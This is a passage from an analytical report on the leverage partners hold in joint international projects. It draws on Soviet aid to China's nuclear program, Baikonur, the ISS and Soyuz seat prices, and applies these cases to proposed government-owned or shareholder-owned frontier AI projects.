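Investor-state tribunals mainly hear claims from companies and private individuals. A government that funds a joint AI project directly usually cannot bring one, and the ICSID Convention covers only disputes between a state and a national of another state. The government might instead invest through a state-owned company, such as Sweden's Vattenfall, which was able to sue Germany. But tribunals may ask whether such a company acted commercially or as an arm of its government, and they could reject a claim from a company set up to vote on the military use of AI.

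Governments can write an arbitration clause into the project's founding treaty or agree to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. Enforcement is then mainly political. If a state ignores a judgment of the Court, the other side can go to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. In 1986 the Court ruled against the United States over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. A partner in a project hosted by the United States or China would face the same obstacle. The partner could also suspend some of its own obligations to the host, but this would put pressure on the host only if the host still needed something from the partner.

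Money may be enough for a pension fund that helped to pay for the buildings, but it is a poor substitute for the influence a government joined to gain over which models the project trains, how it tests them and who may use them. Nobody sells that influence elsewhere, so a tribunal would have no market price from which to calculate damages. A tribunal might order the host to restore the partner's votes or access, as the arbitrator in the Texaco case ordered Libya to resume the concessions, but the ICSID Convention obliges foreign courts to enforce only the payment of money. If the case took twelve years, as ConocoPhillips's did, the model in dispute would be long out of date.

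The prospect of paying can still discourage a host from breaking the agreement, especially if the money is easy to collect. The host could place a large deposit in a third country before construction began, waive its immunity over that money and let a tribunal release it to the partners within months of a breach. This would spare them most of the search for assets that has occupied the Yukos shareholders. But the deposit would have to be larger than the host's gain from taking control. Ten billion dollars might deter a government that valued sole control of the project at 8 billion, but not one that valued it at 100 billion.

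## What the Soviet Union kept and lost by withdrawing from joint projects in China

A government that cannot collect damages from a host state may still be able to withhold something the host needs. The Soviet Union was in this position in China in the 1950s. It gave up its half share in four joint companies there in 1955, and in 1960 it called home the experts who were helping China build a nuclear industry. Both times China kept what stood on its territory. The nuclear withdrawal better shows what a departing partner can still deny the host, because much of the work was unfinished.

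### The joint companies

Soviet investors were in Xinjiang, China's far northwest, long before the Communists ruled it. Fedyshyn writes in *Soviet Retreat in Sinkiang?* that the Soviet Union had a virtual economic monopoly there by the mid-1930s. A Soviet Politburo decision published by the Wilson Center gives the terms of one early venture, an oil refinery at Dushanzi. The two sides split the profit equally, and each bought half the output. Xinjiang provided the land for free, and the guards worked for the Soviet oil ministry. After 25 years Xinjiang could buy the refinery back.

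Stalin and Mao Zedong agreed on similar ventures soon after the Communist victory of 1949. According to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, an agreement of March 27, 1950, set up one company for oil and gas in Xinjiang and another for non-ferrous and rare metals. The other two joint companies ran civil aviation and a shipyard at Dalian. The two governments split the shares and profits equally, and their representatives alternated in the top posts. The oil and metals companies were to last thirty years.

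The companies were unpopular despite their equal shares. Three days after the agreement, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee (1950) warned provincial officials of "great agitation" among students in Beijing, who suspected that the deal damaged China's sovereignty. Some called the Soviet Union an aggressor and their own government traitorous. *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954* attributes further dissent to the special privileges that Soviet experts and the Xinjiang ventures kept. In July 1958, Mao also complained to the Soviet ambassador that Stalin had demanded the four joint enterprises and spheres of influence in Xinjiang and the northeast.

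The companies lasted about five years. When Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, the two governments agreed that the Soviet Union would transfer all its shares to China on January 1, 1955. China would pay for them over several years with its usual exports.

The Soviet Union had put money into wells and ore workings that it could not move, and China ended up with all of them a quarter of a century early. This resembles an obsolescing bargain, but China did not threaten to seize the companies and had strong reasons not to. It relied on the Soviet Union for credit at one percent interest and for help with fifty large industrial plants. In Thomas and Worrall's terms, the relationship's future value was far greater than anything China could have gained by taking a few oil wells.

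The timing suggests a political trade. Stalin had died in 1953, and Khrushchev was competing for the leadership. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue from Chinese and Russian archives that he courted Mao because he needed Mao's political support at home. On the same visit he offered China a small research reactor. So China's bargaining position improved after the investment, but mainly because of a change in Moscow. Sunk costs may have made the shares easier to give up, since they were worth little to an owner on bad terms with the host.

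The Soviet Union had also handed over a more valuable asset, the Changchun Railway in Manchuria, before Khrushchev was in charge. It returned the railway in December 1952 without asking for payment, according to *The Common Program of the People's Republic of China 1949-1954*, whereas it sold its stakes in the joint companies to China on easy credit.

A joint uranium venture ended similarly. Under an agreement of January 1955, the two countries explored for uranium in China, and China was to sell the Soviet Union whatever it did not need. In July 1956 Moscow proposed to withdraw its investment and leave China to run the mines, while Soviet experts stayed in their jobs and Soviet factories kept selling equipment. The Soviet Union gave up ownership, which offered little leverage over China, but kept control of the supply of experts and equipment.

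In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai argued that the Soviet nuclear program needed Chinese ore and that Moscow promised full-scale help to get it. Shen and Xia reject this because of the 1956 change. In *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (2019), Ichikawa still counts uranium among the Soviet motives, citing a letter in which the physicist Igor Kurchatov and two senior officials urged nuclear aid to allies that had uranium deposits.

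### What the Soviet Union promised and delivered

Khrushchev needed Mao's support again in June 1957, after defeating rivals who had tried to remove him. Mao backed him, and within weeks Moscow agreed to discuss the military help it had been avoiding. On October 15, 1957, the two governments signed an agreement on new defence technology. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles and help in designing a test site. An agreement in September 1958 set completion dates of 1959 or 1960 for the individual projects.

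The Soviet Union delivered much of this. A research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) were working by the summer of 1958. Sixty railway cars brought R-2 missiles and their equipment, and 103 Soviet specialists came to teach the Chinese army how to use them. Designers from the Soviet weapons centre lectured in China on how to build and detonate a bomb.

China also learned a great deal in the Soviet Union. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, opened in 1956 with eleven member states. The Soviet Union paid half of its costs and China a fifth, and the institute's rules entitled every member to the research results. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked there for more than three years and became a vice director before returning to China in 1960. China could not have taken the institute's accelerator, but its physicists brought home what they had learned.

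The Soviet side held back its newest work. Its bomb designers could describe only a 1951 design, and each could lecture only on the part he had worked on. The R-2 missile it supplied was already out of service in the Soviet army. Moscow refused to share nuclear-submarine technology and would not accept Chinese trainees at its own enrichment plants. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons research, thought the Soviet aim was "to keep a substantial distance ahead of us". A partner that holds back its newest work still has something to offer later, much like the chemical companies Moran studied, which built in stages.

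At the same time, China was trying to reduce its dependence on the Soviet Union. Sending its uranium there for enrichment would have been cheaper, but in March 1957 China decided to go ahead with a plant of its own, though a smaller one than first planned, because it wanted an independent nuclear force, according to *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017). China's request had surprised Soviet negotiators, who then offered equipment they had just retired.

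### The refusal of the sample bomb

Relations worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting the Soviet Union. Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag it into a war with the United States. China also delayed handing over an unexploded American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and when the missile arrived, a key part of its guidance system was missing.

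Moscow began to stall. It asked China to build a secure storeroom for the model bomb, then objected that the storeroom was not secure enough. By one Russian account, the model and its papers sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while nobody gave the order to send them. On June 20, 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery to avoid endangering talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. It added that China would not need the information yet, because the country was at least two years from producing the material for a bomb.

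Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant this as a warning. Soviet experts remained, and Moscow went on approving other military help. But China treated it as a reason to hurry. That July, its leaders decided to develop the bomb themselves within eight years, and they later named the project 596 after the year and month of the letter. The China Project's *The story of China’s first atomic bomb* describes a parallel program that China had already begun while the two countries were still working together, in case Soviet aid stopped.

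The effect was clearest at the Lanzhou enrichment plant, which the Soviet Union was helping to build. A uranium bomb needs uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235, a lighter type of atom that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The plant pumped uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, through thousands of porous membranes, each of which let the lighter atoms through slightly more easily.

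According to China's official history, in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), the ministry in charge ordered the builders in late 1959 to get the main machinery in while the Soviet experts were still there to install it. In December the experts found the building too dirty for the machines and said that cleaning it would take over a month. More than 1,400 people cleaned it in 24 hours. Workers installed the first machines on December 27, and 595 key staff gained a basic understanding of the technology before the experts left. The account is triumphal, but its dates match Zhang's. The warning had given China a year to take in as much as it could.

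### What the experts left behind

The Soviet Union recalled its experts from China in the summer of 1960. Those at the main atomic research institute left in June, and the last of those working for the nuclear industry had gone by August 23. They took important blueprints and burned some of the technical data at Lanzhou, although a few quietly left papers for their Chinese colleagues. Chinese teams later pieced together shredded documents.

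Sources disagree about how many experts had come.

| Number | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Soviet specialists in the nuclear ministry, as a former Chinese vice minister recalled |
| 640 | Specialists who helped the nuclear program, according to Russian sources |
| 233 | Experts on the design and construction of nuclear plants, July 1955 to the end of 1959 |
| 154 | Nuclear experts (111) and uranium geologists (43) sent in 1958 |

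The two smaller figures cover particular jobs or a single year, so they don't contradict the others. The two larger ones are harder to reconcile, and the higher one comes from a recollection published more than forty years later.

According to Shen and Xia, the Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear industrial projects, and only nine were complete in September 1960. Sixteen had finished or nearly finished designs, and thirteen had all or nearly all of their equipment. Nine had to shut down entirely because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials.

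How long China needed to finish a plant depended heavily on how far the work had got.

| Part of the program | When the experts left | First production or operation |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou enrichment plant | Main building finished, most machinery on site, some components missing | January 1964 |
| Uranium hexafluoride plant | Construction just begun, production technology refused | November 1963, with a pilot line from 1960 |
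| Plutonium reactor at Jiuquan | Foundations only | October 1966 |
| Plant to extract the plutonium | Process not settled | September 1968 (pilot plant) |

At Lanzhou, the Chinese staff had most of the hardware but had never run it. A survey in 1961 found 1,395 problems. Workers replaced more than 5,000 valves and stopped more than 10,000 leaks, while factories across the country tried to make the components the Soviet Union had not sent. The plant also had nothing to process, because Moscow had cancelled the promised first supplies of uranium hexafluoride. Chemists in Beijing made the plant's first feed, 18.5 tons of the compound, in two simple furnaces, each about two metres high.

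After the Soviet Union withdrew, China lacked the resources for both the Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant and the plutonium reactor, so it concentrated on Lanzhou and suspended the reactor. The withdrawal therefore affected China's choice of uranium over plutonium for its first bomb. Lanzhou produced 90 percent enriched uranium on January 14, 1964, and China exploded a uranium device on October 16.

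Losing its partner had some advantages for China. Chinese engineers found a new way to start the Lanzhou machines in groups, which yielded enriched uranium half a year sooner than the Soviet start-up plan would have. In 1964 China also replaced the Soviet method of extracting plutonium with an American one, PUREX. It might have kept the Soviet method if Soviet advisers had still been in charge.

### How much delay the withdrawal caused

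Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal "might have slowed China's progress considerably", but they don't estimate by how many years. The Soviet letter of June 1959 allows a rough estimate, because it put China at least two years from having material for a bomb, which means mid-1961 at the earliest. China had the material in January 1964, about two and a half years after that.

That difference is only a rough guide to the delay. The letter was written to justify a refusal, so its estimate of how long China would have to wait anyway may be too high, in which case the delay was longer. But the economic collapse and famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward would have slowed the work even with Soviet experts on site. A delay of one to three years seems most plausible.

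The sample bomb probably mattered less than the missing people and parts. Chinese weapon designers started exploring the science of the bomb in early 1960, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), and understood the main principles by the end of 1962. They were still more than a year away from having the enriched uranium for a bomb. Even if the sample had arrived on time, China could not have tested a bomb until the Lanzhou enrichment plant was working.

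Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had shortened China's program by at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this and argues that the aid became a hindrance in the longer term. China's official history stresses the country's own efforts. Each government had an interest in its own version. Shen and Xia's middle position fits the evidence better. They argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the recall came too late to prevent the test. Khrushchev told Japanese visitors in early October 1964 that China could explode a bomb because of the equipment and training it had received.

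By contrast, Moscow had refused to help at all with nuclear submarines. China began work on one in 1958, using fragments of foreign information, and did not bring its land-based test reactor up to power until July 1970. The refusal does not explain all twelve years, because China gave priority to the bomb and the Cultural Revolution then disrupted construction. Still, the contrast suggests that a partner has more power over technology it has never shared than over a plant it leaves half built.

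The delay a departing partner causes is a practical measure of its power, and this would also be true of a partner that withdrew chips or researchers from a joint AI project. The host weighs the delay against doing what the partner wants. Khrushchev wanted a more cautious ally that would consult him and support a test ban. Mao would accept several years' delay rather than be that kind of ally, so even a damaging withdrawal did not change his policy.

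Withdrawing the experts also used up the Soviet Union's influence over China's nuclear program. While they were in China, Moscow could threaten to remove them or offer to send more. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to supply the model bomb a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow without leverage. In 1969, after fighting on the border, Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet Union would attack their nuclear plants. They hurried to build a second plutonium complex at Guangyuan, in the southwest, this time without Soviet help.

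## Baikonur and the International Space Station: dependence in both directions

It was much harder for one side to continue alone at Baikonur or on the International Space Station than at China's half-built nuclear plants. Kazakhstan owns Baikonur's launch pads, and Russia owns the rockets. The station's Russian and American parts depend on each other to stay in orbit and keep working.

### How Russia came to rent its own launch site

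The Soviet Union began building Baikonur in the Kazakh steppe in 1955 and launched the first satellite and the first human spaceflight from there. When Kazakhstan became independent in 1991, it took ownership of the site, but the factories that made the rockets and spacecraft were mostly in Russia. Vernon's investor chooses a country before building, whereas Russia had to start bargaining with Kazakhstan after the site was already built.

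In 1994 Kazakhstan agreed to lease Baikonur to Russia for twenty years at 115 million dollars a year, and in 2004 the two governments extended the lease to 2050. Kazakhstan keeps sovereignty over the land, but Russia runs the cosmodrome and the neighbouring town, largely under Russian law and with its own police and courts. Kazakhstan still has a say over launch plans and the zones where used rocket stages fall.

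The host's share has not grown as Vernon's theory would predict. The basic rent is still 115 million dollars, and inflation has more than halved its buying power since 1994. Kazakhstan's finance ministry expects about 135 million dollars from Russia in 2027, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Казахстане ждут от России 135 миллионов долларов за аренду "Байконура"* (2026), but that sum covers more than the cosmodrome. Kazakhstan has had little to gain from ending the lease, because without Russia it would have no rockets to launch from the site. This resembles the invented copper mine when only the company's engineers could run it.

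### Crashes, launch permissions and Baiterek

Kazakhstan's leverage comes mainly from the rockets flying over its territory and sometimes falling on it. The Proton, Russia's heavy rocket, burns a highly toxic fuel called heptyl. After a Proton crashed in July 1999, Kazakhstan suspended launches, which threatened a supply flight to the Russian space station Mir. Kazakhstan used the safety dispute to press for overdue rent, and let launches resume once Russia had promised to pay. Another Proton crashed near its pad in July 2013, and Protons did not fly again until the end of September.

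Kazakhstan has also used its power to refuse permission. In 2012 a dispute over a drop zone delayed the launch of a European weather satellite from May to September. For 2013, Kazakhstan wanted to allow only 12 of the 17 Proton launches Russia had planned, and Russia threatened to reconsider their joint projects. These measures delayed Russia and cost it money, but none enabled Kazakhstan to launch anything itself.

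In 2004 the two countries agreed on Baiterek, a joint venture to build a pad for Angara, a new Russian rocket with cleaner fuel. The venture was supposed to give Kazakhstan a larger role. Costs rose, and Russia built Angara's pads on its own territory instead. The partners then considered Zenit, a Ukrainian-made rocket, but settled on another new Russian rocket, the Soyuz-5, after relations between Russia and Ukraine broke down.

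Here the host was the one exposed to a hold-up. Kazakhstan was responsible for the ground facilities and Russia for the rocket, so Kazakhstan was paying for a launch pad that would be of little use if Russia delivered the rocket late or chose another site.

In March 2023, Kazakh authorities froze the property of TsENKI, the Russian state company that runs the launch facilities, and barred its head from leaving the country. The dispute was over a debt of about $30 million connected with Baiterek. Because TsENKI could not take its equipment home, the freeze was an effective way to demand payment. But the debt was only about a quarter of one year's rent, and Kazakhstan did not try to take over the cosmodrome. Both the launches and Baiterek continued. By July 2026 the Soyuz-5 had flown, according to an interview with Dmitry Bakanov, head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos (Кузнецов 2026, *Баканов*).

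### What Vostochny changes

Russia has built its own launch site at Vostochny, in its Far East, and has used it since 2016. This improves Russia's outside option even if Russia never leaves Baikonur.

Suppose Baikonur is worth 500 million dollars a year to Russia when Russia has no other launch site. Russia would then pay any rent up to that amount. If Vostochny could take over launches worth 400 million at no extra cost, Baikonur would add only 100 million, and Russia would do better to leave than to pay 115 million in rent.

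Vostochny can't yet replace Baikonur for crewed launches. It has no pad equipped for them, and a rocket flying from there to the station would spend much of its ascent over the ocean, where rescuers would struggle to reach a crew after a failed launch. Plesetsk, Russia's military site, is too far north to be a good substitute. Russia can therefore move many of its satellite launches out of Baikonur more easily than its crewed ones, so Kazakhstan's bargaining position depends increasingly on human spaceflight.

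Bakanov said that Russia had no plans to wind down any of the three sites and that nine Proton rockets remained to be launched. Once they have flown, Kazakhstan will be rid of their toxic fuel, but Russia will have one less reason to stay at Baikonur.

Kazakhstan is looking for an alternative too. Dexter (2026), in *Байконур перестанет быть эксклюзивом для России*, describes a plan to turn Baikonur into an international space hub, prompted by a decline in launches. If other countries launched rockets there, Kazakhstan would lose less if Russia left. But a launch pad is designed around a particular rocket, so most newcomers would have to build their own or rebuild an old one. They would then have sunk costs under the same host government, as Russia does.

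### The damaged pad

In November 2025, the launch of the Soyuz MS-28 spacecraft badly damaged pad 31/6 at Baikonur when a service platform fell into the trench below. Russia had retired the pad from which Yuri Gagarin flew, so 31/6 was the only one it still used for crews. For a few months Russia could not send anyone into orbit on its own rockets, although it had three launch sites.

Russia repaired the pad early in 2026. Nieuws.nl's *Beschadigd lanceerplatform Bajkonoer weer in gebruik* (2026) reported that on July 14 a crew launched from it for the first time since the accident. By then Russia was flying crews only about every eight months, so the repair fitted between crew flights. Supply launches from Baikonur have also continued, and Sputnik's *Baikonur Cosmodrome* lists one in late November 2026.

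The accident left Kazakhstan poorly placed to ask for more, even though Russia had nowhere else to launch its own crewed spacecraft. Kazakhstan had no crew launches to offer while the pad was out of use, and refusing to let Russia repair it would have ruined the most valuable part of Kazakhstan's own site. Russia could also still send a cosmonaut to the station on an American spacecraft, as it did in February, when Andrey Fedyaev flew on SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

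### What each part of the station supplies

The station consists of two connected segments. Roscosmos runs the Russian one, and NASA runs the other with the European, Japanese and Canadian agencies. The dependence between them began with the first modules. NASA OIG's *NASA's Efforts to Maximize Research on the International Space Station* (2013), an audit by the agency's inspector general, describes what each supplied:

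| Module | Launched | What it provided at first |
|---|---|---|
| Zarya (built in Russia) | November 1998 | Electrical power, storage, propulsion and guidance |
| Unity (American) | December 1998 | Connections for fluids, life support, power and data, and six docking places |
| Zvezda (Russian) | July 2000 | Living quarters, environmental systems, electronic controls and more docking places |

As the station grew, the Americans took over most of the power supply. Their solar arrays now also feed the Russian segment, and American satellites carry much of the station's communications. Gyroscopes, heavy spinning wheels in the American segment, keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel. But they gradually reach their limit, and Russian thrusters then have to fire to reset them. The station would also eventually fall if Russian engines didn't push it back up as thin air slows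 it down.

Neither side can therefore detach its segment and leave. The modules share power, data and air, and their builders designed them to be assembled in orbit but not to be separated decades later. Even if Russia could detach its segment, its old modules would lose much of their power supply, and NASA's segment could not hold its orbit for long.

At least one American and one Russian must also be aboard at all times to operate the station's two segments (*Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*, 2026). Each country therefore needs a way to get its crew there, and for nine years the United States had none of its own.

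### The price of a Soyuz seat

NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, before any American replacement was ready. Until 2020 it could send astronauts into orbit only on Russia's three-seat Soyuz, which made Roscosmos its only supplier of crew transport.

| Launch date | Price per seat (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 22 |
| 2010 | 25 |
| First half of 2011 | 28 |
| Second half of 2011 | 43 |
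| 2014 | 55.6 |
| 2015 | 60 |
| 2016 to mid-2017 | 71 |
| Highest price by 2020 | about 90 |

Most of these prices come from the 2013 audit, and the highest comes from a later statement by NASA OIG. NASA bought a total of 70 seats for about 3.9 billion dollars, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019).

The sharpest price increase came just as the Shuttle stopped flying, which looks like a textbook hold-up. NASA's station office said the price rose because the agency needed more seats and Russia had to modernize its factories to supply them. That may well account for the jump in 2011, but not for the price then doubling again. In 2015, NASA agreed to pay about 81 million dollars a seat for 2018, although the rouble had by then lost about half its value against the dollar, which should have lowered the dollar cost of building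 a Russian spacecraft.

By a rough calculation, NASA paid a premium of about $375 million for the 12 seats it bought for flights after 2017. Those seats cost an average of $79.7 million each. If the price had risen only with American inflation after the jump to $43 million, a seat would have cost about $48 million in 2018 or 2019. The true premium could be larger if the $43 million price already included one, or smaller if Russia had previously sold seats below cost.

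Yet Russia charged NASA less than it could have. Six seats a year at 80 million dollars each cost 480 million, while NASA was spending 3 to 4 billion a year on the station and would surely have paid more to avoid leaving its laboratories empty. But a higher price would have strengthened the case in Congress for an American spacecraft, and Roscosmos needed both the income and the American half of the station.

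Congress was slow to pay for the alternative, commercial crew spacecraft. NASA asked for $1.68 billion for them over 2012 and 2013 and received $895 million. A later audit, quoted in Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion*, estimated that NASA could have saved close to $1 billion in payments to Russia for 2017 and 2018 alone if the spacecraft had been ready by 2015.

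Besides the price, NASA faced a shortage of Soyuz seats. Roscosmos planned to halve its Soyuz flights from 2020 because it expected the American spacecraft to be ready. Those spacecraft were late, and Roscosmos could not quickly add flights because a Soyuz takes three years to build. NASA's 2019 audit warned that the number of astronauts in its segment of the station could fall from three to one, leaving little time for research. NASA also needed a waiver from an American sanctions law before it could pay Russia for more seats.

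### What changed when Crew Dragon flew

Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in 2020. Roscosmos had sold Soyuz seats for some 80 million dollars each, but in July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to swap seats, with Americans flying on Soyuz and Russians on Crew Dragon. Gizmodo reported that no money would change hands.

The swap protects both sides, because if either spacecraft has to stop flying, the other still brings someone who can run each segment. *NASA and Russia will keep launching each other's astronauts to ISS* quotes NASA's explanation that each spacecraft at the station should include people trained on both the Russian and the American systems. This mattered in January 2026, when a medical problem forced a Crew Dragon crew to return early. Chris Williams, who had arrived on a Soyuz, was the only American aboard until the next crew came in February.

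Ending its dependence on Soyuz was expensive for NASA. NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* puts the value of NASA's contracts with SpaceX and Boeing at over 8 billion dollars, about twice what it spent on Soyuz seats, although the contracts cover both development and flights. Boeing's Starliner is unlikely to be certified before 2027. If NASA had hired only Boeing, it might still be paying Russia. In practice, NASA now relies on SpaceX, which gives the company some of the leverage Roscosmos used to have. But SpaceX works under American law, and NASA can enforce its contracts in court.

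### Threats to leave

Russia has threatened more than once to leave the station. In 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin suggested that the Americans use a trampoline to reach it. He then said Russia would not continue after 2020. Within a year, Russia agreed to stay until 2024.

After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Rogozin, by then the head of Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from crashing onto the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. Moscow dismissed him on July 15, the day the agencies announced the seat swap. Eleven days later his successor, Yuri Borisov, said that Russia would leave "after 2024". Russia later committed to staying until 2028, and in July 2026 it extended that commitment to 2030.

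Carrying out these threats would have hurt Russia immediately, because it had no other station to send cosmonauts to and a replacement was years away. The threats were more useful for seeking relief from sanctions, and each extension left Russia able to make them again.

NASA has also been reducing the harm a Russian departure could do. Two American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit, Cygnus in 2022 and Dragon in 2024. NASA once expected to use Russian spacecraft to bring the station down, but it has now hired SpaceX to build a vehicle for that.

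Interdependent partners have to live with each other's faults, even when nobody makes threats. A tunnel in the Russian segment has leaked air for years, and the agencies disagree about how dangerous this is. In June 2026, five of the seven people aboard sheltered in Crew Dragon while the other two prepared to make repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant, and the problem remains. NASA can press for a better repair but cannot easily do without the segment.

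### Cooperation with a known end

Russia and the United States have made a joint plan to end the station's operations at the end of 2030, according to a Russian government statement reported in *俄美制定联合计划，国际空间站运行拟于2030年底结束* (郝, 2026). *Congress wants the International Space Station to keep flying until 2032* reports that a bill approved by a US Senate committee in March would move retirement to September 30, 2032. The bill still needed to pass both houses and be signed by the president. An extension would also require Russia's consent, which would give Moscow another chance to bargain.

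In Thomas and Worrall's model, a deal collapses if its final year is known, but the station has no output to seize. A partner that stopped cooperating in 2030 would lose power or propulsion the same day, so the two segments will depend on each other until the station comes down.

Mutual dependence protected the partners' access to the station better than it protected them from price increases. From 2011 to 2020, Russia needed American electrical power and NASA needed Russian propulsion, yet the price Russia charged NASA for a Soyuz seat still tripled. The increases ended only when a second supplier became available. Governments that divide an AI project into interdependent parts could face the same problem if only one member supplies something the others must keep buying.

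A joint project is better protected when its parts are of no use separately, and this is only partly true of Baikonur. Russia can launch some of its rockets from Vostochny, and Kazakhstan hopes to find other tenants, so each could gain by depending less on the other. The lease runs until twenty years after the International Space Station's planned end. Unless Russia's next station also depends on crews launched from Baikonur, Kazakhstan could lose its strongest leverage over Russia long before the lease expires.

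## What partners in a joint AI project would sink, and what the host would hold

No group of governments has yet set up a joint project to build frontier AI models, so the terms of one exist only in proposals. The two most concrete proposals differ over who should own the project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, describes a project that governments own together. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) instead proposes letting governments and private investors around the world buy shares in AI companies. Both aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Both also use the United States as their main example of a host.

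### A project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought models its proposed AI project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a worldwide satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to what they invested. The project would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

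| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing", which do no frontier training of their own | 10% |
| Later investors, both countries and companies | 23% |

Partners' votes are proportional to their shares, except that companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include which company builds the models, what limits to place on them, when to deploy them and whether to release their weights. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

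Counting founders as well as votes protects the other eight founders, since any four of them could block a major decision. If only votes counted, all eight together could not block one, because the United States and the remaining investors would hold 85 percent of the votes.

The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note leaves out the count of founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. Under that text, selling shares to companies would strengthen the United States' voting position, because those shares would no longer carry votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, and could also make major decisions alone. Enforcing the agreement is a major decision, so under either version the United States could block a vote to enforce it against itself.

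The treaty would also be temporary, with members agreeing on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They would therefore probably negotiate those terms after the partners had paid and stopped their own work, when Vernon would expect the partners to be weakest. Intelsat is a more hopeful precedent, since Bostrom notes that the United States dominated it at first but other countries later gained more power. But several countries also launched their own satellite systems, whereas members of the AI project would promise not to train rival models.

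Forethought presents all this as work in progress. In a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the note, the author reports having become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

### Shares in an AI company

Bostrom's plan is closer to the present AI industry. In its fullest version, a single American company develops AGI and people all over the world buy its shares. Foreign governments may buy them too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country.

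A share's voting power need not match its claim on profits. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, while the others might go to founders and to citizens of countries that accepted common rules on AI. If 1 percent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one vote each, that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. A country that owned a fifth of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2 percent of the votes.

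The company would remain under American law. The US government could still stop it from releasing a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalize it, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom prefers this to a new international body because courts and investors already understand property rights, and because negotiating a treaty could take years.

### What the partners would give up

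| Contribution | What a departing partner could recover |
|---|---|
| Money | The price of its shares, if it can find a buyer |
| Chips | Those on its own territory |
| Data | Its own copy, although models trained on the data would keep what they had learned |
| Staff | Those who chose to come home, with what they had learned |
| National AI programme | Whatever it could rebuild, which would probably be less each year |

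Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If the founders paid in proportion to their shares, the eight smaller ones would owe $150 billion of that. Most of the money would go on buildings, electricity and chips, and a partner could not get it back by leaving.

Giving up a national programme could weaken a partner more than paying its contribution. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member needs the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations). It must also accept oversight to ensure that the model cannot do much to automate AI research. The project could later raise the compute limit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 200 times the limit, may be possible by 2030.

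Suppose the joint project promises a partner benefits worth 60 billion dollars and, when it signs, keeping its own programme would be worth 40 billion. The partner closes its programme and joins. A year later, restarting would be worth only 25 billion, because its best researchers have moved and the leading models have improved. After three years, it would be worth 5 billion. The partner will stay as long as the project gives it more than restarting would, so the host can cut the partner's benefits to just above 25 billion after one year and just above 5 billion after three. The partner's bargaining position weakens even if it puts no more money into the project.

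A mining company's alternatives to the deal get worse mainly once, when it builds the mine, and it still has its engineers and its other mines. A government that had closed its only frontier AI programme would have no comparable fallback. A government that never had such a programme would give up only the chance to start one, perhaps with others. Forethought suggests that the partners could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" to get better terms from the United States, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. That threat is most useful before they sign the treaty, because the treaty would forbid them to carry it out afterwards.

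A partner could avoid the decline if its researchers worked on the newest models, because what they learned could make it better able to continue alone. Chinese physicists similarly brought valuable knowledge home from the Soviet-led institute at Dubna. But the host might keep the partner's researchers away from the newest models for security reasons.

A partner could also keep its own programme for longer. Belfield proposes an American-led allied project that would begin with a pilot, grow gradually and absorb the remaining projects only in its fourth phase. Under Bostrom's plan, countries could invest without closing their own programmes, although the United States might press them to close those programmes if it wanted a single global project.

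### What the host would control

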